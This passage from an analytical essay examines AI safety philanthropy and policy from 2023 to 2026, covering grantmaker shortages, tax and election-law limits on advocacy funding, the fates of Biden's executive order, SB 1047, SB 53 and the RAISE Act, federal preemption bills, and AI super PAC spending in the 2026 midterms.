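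The governance team, which would have handled much of the new interest from politicians, was also overstretched. Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) reported that its teams had turned down promising projects because nobody had time to investigate them. Coefficient Giving also suspected that its teams were spending tens of millions of dollars in ways that a few more hours of thought would have improved. In its example, an investigator who finds that a planned $200,000 grant would achieve nothing frees as much money as a new $200,000 donation would provide.

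That announcement came out on 29 September 2023, a month before the executive order and the Bletchley summit, so people hired through it could not have helped fund work on either. Recruiting grantmakers was another kind of groundwork, and even the field's best-prepared funder did it too late.

The shortage of grantmakers persisted as the money grew. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. It said that if it hired one fewer person, the money that person would have directed would usually sit in an account for another year.

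One sceptical reader said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't recruit temporary grantmakers, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, to spend a month or two on applications. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups that could use more money want it from other funders, that some uses fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that staff cannot recheck every grantee's needs every few months. New staff would also spend much of their time finding gaps and persuading capable people to start organisations to fill them.

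A donor who arrived late could quickly give to well-known groups by copying an experienced funder. Finding a founder for a new organisation takes much longer, and a new group can get money faster than it can find suitable people, as the Center for AI Policy did.

### What the law allows

Tax law makes gifts to advocacy groups more expensive than gifts to charities. Suppose a donor pays income tax at 37% and can deduct charitable gifts in full. Giving $100,000 to a 501(c)(3) charity costs the donor $63,000 after tax. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group aren't deductible, so the same $63,000 funds only $63,000 of advocacy. Each advocacy dollar therefore has to do about 1.6 times as much good (100 ÷ 63) to be the better choice.

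Money already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund often cannot go to 501(c)(4) groups. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that such restrictions make about 38% of American giving unavailable to these groups.

Some charities can pass on a limited amount to advocacy groups. Manifund was willing to commit $50,000 of its budget for such grants to the Center for AI Policy, but was unsure whether it could support the full $400,000 the group requested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed several advocacy groups, announced in 2025 that it would limit its funding for them. Founders Pledge did not fund them, and the Long-Term Future Fund appears never to have done so. The Center estimated that about 40% of its work would have qualified for charitable money, so it wanted a sister charity.

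Election law also limits how much one person may give a federal candidate. In 2025 and 2026 the maximum is $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so raising $700,000 this way takes at least 100 people, however rich they are. Super PACs can accept far more but may not give it to the candidate.

This matters to AI safety because two state legislators who had written AI safety laws, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, were running for Congress. Dickens considered giving to both. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told him that its political action committee, which can give directly to candidates, depended on small donors because of the legal limits. A billionaire who had waited since 2019 could give a candidate no more than a well-paid engineer could. A campaign needed many people who already cared about the subject, and finding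 and persuading them takes years.

### Whose money it is

Even when a gift is legal, its source can affect a policy group's credibility. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, noted in October 2025 that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European donors.

An extra million dollars from Good Ventures might therefore do less for a conservative think tank than a smaller sum from a Republican business owner. Refusing some money can also help. The Center for AI Policy said on its *2024 Democratic National Convention* page that it took no industry funding, which made it harder to accuse the group of protecting the leading AI companies. Green-Lowe believed his group had helped shift press coverage of AI safety from suspicion of billionaires to interest in its proposals, though he offered no measurements.

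A donor's lack of ties to AI companies or the effective altruism movement was as valuable to a policy group in 2025 as in 2019, and perhaps more so, since reporters had begun to ask who funded such groups. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, welcomed individual gifts of any size because they would show that it had broad support.

By October 2025, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Their gifts gave grantees more supporters, and the advice spared each donor the work that Dickens had done alone. But if most of them followed the same advice, their judgements would be less independent, and they would tend to miss the same good groups.

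## Whether the gains lasted and whether the window reopened

Getting a policy adopted in 2023 was worth less if the next government cancelled it. Most of that year's policies were executive orders, new government offices and international declarations, which were easy to cancel because they need no vote in a legislature. Donors who had missed the chance could hope for another. If politicians take up AI again every few years, money saved in 2023 may still be useful later.

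### What became of the 2023 policies

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. The order's reporting threshold, which owed more to groundwork than any other 2023 policy did, lost its legal force. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the new administration as dismantling Biden's AI policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

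| Policy of 2023 | What happened to it | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Its compute threshold, in state laws |
| US AI Safety Institute | New name and purpose in June 2025 | An office that tests AI models |
| UK AI Safety Institute | New name in February 2025 | An active research and testing body |
| Summit series | Less attention to safety from 2025 | The meetings and a scientific report |
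| Senate AI Insight Forums | A policy roadmap in May 2024 | No significant law |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024, amended in July 2026 | Most of the law, with some duties postponed |

Only the AI Act went through a legislature, which made it much harder to undo. The EU did postpone part of it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned. But the rules for general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute had worked on since 2021, had already taken effect in August 2025.

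The two institutes survived under new names. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and told its institute to concentrate on crime and national security. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still does much of its original work, and in December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Early grants that trained people to test AI models have therefore kept more of their value than one might expect from the early work on the executive order's text.

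France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and Berger thought the meeting sidelined discussion of safety. The US and the UK declined to sign its declaration. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. Perhaps the most durable product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio that has appeared in two editions.

Berger wrote that politicians had shown less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. As evidence from the United States, he cited the Senate's forums, which had led to no meaningful legislation, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He also noted that safety concerns had become prominent before AI had done any large public harm, which made the opposition easier to explain.

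By other measures, 2024 was busier than 2023. American states passed more than twice as many AI laws, but few dealt with catastrophic risks. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI. Eighteen had published reports, which gave more weight to AI's benefits than its risks and usually discussed the risks briefly and vaguely. Politicians were still interested in AI, but their interest did much less for the causes that AI safety donors cared about.

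### SB 1047 and the organised opposition

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California, outside groups that helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and also cost more than $100 million. The cost limit was meant to spare small companies.

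The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and keep the ability to shut it down. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

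Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic first asked for changes. Wiener removed a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied about safety, and he limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

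Those concessions did not satisfy OpenAI, Google, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, feared that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and so discourage open-source work. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

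The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he said the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His first objection would have justified a broader bill as easily as a veto, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' campaign influenced him.

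Companies also spent more on lobbying in Washington. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, OpenAI's spending rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024. Microsoft spent almost $20 million over the two years, though it also lobbied on many subjects besides AI.

In August 2025 some of the industry's investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. After fighting a single bill, SB 1047, they were now funding a permanent organisation that could threaten politicians in any state.

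### The narrower state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked experts including Li to study how California should regulate advanced AI. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers be more open about risks, and Wiener based SB 53 on this recommendation. Newsom signed the bill that September.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December.

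| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models and hold back any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
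| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at $100 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that caused serious harm or were about to, while SB 53 mainly penalizes companies for hiding risks or breaking their own safety plans. The companies decide how strict those plans are.

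In 2025 advocates won SB 53, which does much less than SB 1047, the bill they had backed in 2024. But a new governor cannot cancel SB 53 on the first day in office, as a new president could with Biden's order.

Illinois took up the subject with SB 315. By September 2026, Massachusetts legislators were considering a safety bill for the most advanced models. California legislators had passed four more AI bills, which were on their way to Newsom on 9 September. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

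### Preemption and the bills in Congress

AI companies did not want to follow different rules in every state, and many hoped for preemption, a federal law that blocks states from making their own rules on a subject. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal money from states that ignored it. Congress rejected the idea, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

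In 2026, supporters of preempting state AI laws began to offer federal safety rules in exchange. On 4 June, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year.

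House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the terms were better for safety advocates than a year earlier, when the administration had wanted ten years of preemption without any federal safety rules in return.

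Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, a bill they took from the larger draft. Bigger developers would have stricter duties, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

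In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft included a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people) and a federal power to stop the release of dangerous models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

None of these proposals had become law by the November elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027.

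Trump has been the biggest obstacle, and an unpredictable one. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".

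By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He may see a difference between guardrails and robust regulation, but nobody drafting a bill could be sure what he would sign.

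### OpenAI declares the window open

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The title uses Kingdon's term for a period when policy change is possible. In the essay, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before the end of its term. It wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting rules. It also endorsed California's four new bills and listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state measures it had supported.

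Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, Lehane had urged Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European safety arrangements as having met California's requirements. Now he wrote that OpenAI was supporting some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He proposed that states agree on similar safeguards until Congress could write them into national law, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

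OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in some of this. A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow than a growing number of state laws. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would impose much the same costs on its closest competitors as on itself. Lehane argued that safeguards would help business, because people and institutions won't adopt technology they don't trust.

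OpenAI also endorsed the four bills only after California's legislature had passed them, so its endorsements could help persuade Newsom to sign the bills but could not have helped them pass. One of them, the DNA screening bill, regulates a different industry. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future.

Self-interest does not explain everything in the essay, because OpenAI asked for legal duties it could have avoided by keeping quiet and accepted that developers might have to slow down or stop. Whatever its motives, the company had helped defeat a state safety bill in 2024 and now found it useful to ask for a federal one, which is fairly good evidence that the politics had changed.

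### Money and the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Public First, which received much of its money from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. According to a tracker cited by Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, but cryptocurrency companies spent about $170 million of that. Its finding that most of the money in competitive races backed losers is therefore mainly about cryptocurrency.

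The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, which took more than a quarter of the AI money in the whole election. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Public First's $15 million would have funded the Center for AI Policy for more than nine years at its 2025 budget of $1.6 million a year. A super PAC may also influence politicians it never spends money on, by showing that someone will defend them if Leading the Future attacks. But Bores lost even though super PACs backing him outspent his opponents' by almost two to one.

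In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two of its super PACs had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She was beaten by the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

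Supporters of regulation did better on paper. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, report that a committee called Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent in. How impressive that is depends on how close the races were. With an even chance in each, it would win all six only about 1.6% of the time:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016.

If it had picked candidates who each had a 90% chance, it would win all six more than half the time:

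0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

White found this effect in the cryptocurrency industry's results. The industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together also benefited from a very good night for Democrats.

Democrats took control of the House and the Senate, flipping at least seven Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so it is hard to tell whether voters were punishing candidates for their views on AI or for belonging to Trump's party.

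Voters were clearer about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although more people named corruption or the cost of living.

The election may have a larger effect on AI policy than AI had on the vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim wrote on the morning after the vote, when Democrats seemed likely to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need only four Republicans.

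Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 29 short in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign the bill, but that looks optimistic because Trump rejected robust regulation two weeks later.

### What reopened the window

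OpenAI's explanation is that AI advanced, and this probably did change minds in 2026. But Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, well before the capability jump that Lehane was writing about. Persistent advocates and a more modest request better explain those laws.

Accidents may have influenced what went into the bills more than whether anybody wrote them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules for containing AI models. He was also pushing for the committee to take up the bill in September. His colleagues had introduced it in July, and much of it came from a draft published in June. As Kingdon would have expected, Subramanyam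 was linking a new problem to an existing proposal. The incident also supports Berger's view that the absence of visible harm had helped opponents in 2024.

Public opinion also helped, partly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Voters who oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may have no opinion about biological weapons. A politician can still appeal to both them and AI safety advocates with a speech that is tough on AI companies, though a single law might not satisfy both groups.

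Advocacy in the states also gave AI companies a reason to negotiate in Congress, which advocates had failed to move directly. In 2023 a company that disliked regulation could oppose every bill. Once California and New York had passed laws and other states were considering them, companies would have to accept whatever the states decided unless Congress acted. The main proposals of 2026 therefore combined safety requirements with preemption of state laws.

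The evidence does not show exactly how much each cause contributed. State advocacy, the only cause a donor could have paid for, came first and made a federal bargain attractive. Accidents and better models then seem to have made it urgent, and the elections gave more power to the party more likely to write a strict version.

### What the later laws took from 2023 and 2024

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended a federal reporting requirement. But the order had already made the threshold of 10²⁶ operations well known, and state legislators could still copy it to define a frontier model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use it.

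SB 53 also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing centre. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Action California, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, was new, but its co-founder Thomas Woodside had earlier written explanations of language models at CSET. Early donors had helped to pay for CSET, so their funding was still helping to supply people for campaigns in 2025.

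Other ideas disappeared and came back. SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly outside audits, but audits returned in the FRONTIER Act and in California's 2026 bills. Alstott's recommendations to senators in 2023 included screening orders for synthetic DNA, and California's AB 1864 would put a version of this into state law. The Senate's power to block unsafe models resembles a provision in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, although the group had laid off most of its staff more than a year earlier. Several groups had proposed similar powers, so the resemblance does not prove that anyone copied the provision.

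This reuse makes the failures of 2023 and 2024 look less wasteful. A donor who paid for work on SB 1047 got nothing when Newsom vetoed it, but the same coalition won a law a year later. Opponents kept their experience too, and Leading the Future gave them more money and a national organisation.

### What it cost to miss the first window

A donor who missed the opportunities of 2023 and 2024 did get another chance, but in a more crowded field. The earlier rough history of giving suggested that a marginal dollar for AI safety was worth about 0.4 times as much in 2026 as in 2024. If the donor's savings earned 7% a year over those two years, each original dollar would have achieved

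0.4 × 1.07² ≈ 0.46

times as much as it would have in 2024. Political conditions in 2026 would therefore have had to make each project about 2.2 times as effective for the donor to break even.

That might be true of some advocacy. The 0.4 comes from AI safety funding as a whole, most of which cannot pay for unlimited lobbying, so a donor with 501(c)(4) money may have faced much less competition. It is less likely to be true of election spending, where $15 million in one primary was not enough to win.

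Donors who missed the first window also missed the chance to help organisations gain experience, which their savings cannot replace. When work on SB 53 began, Encode had already lost one campaign in California and knew which legislators, companies and experts it had to deal with. A donor who arrived in 2026 could pay for Encode's next campaign, but an organisation starting that year would have had only a few months to learn the same things before Congress went home.
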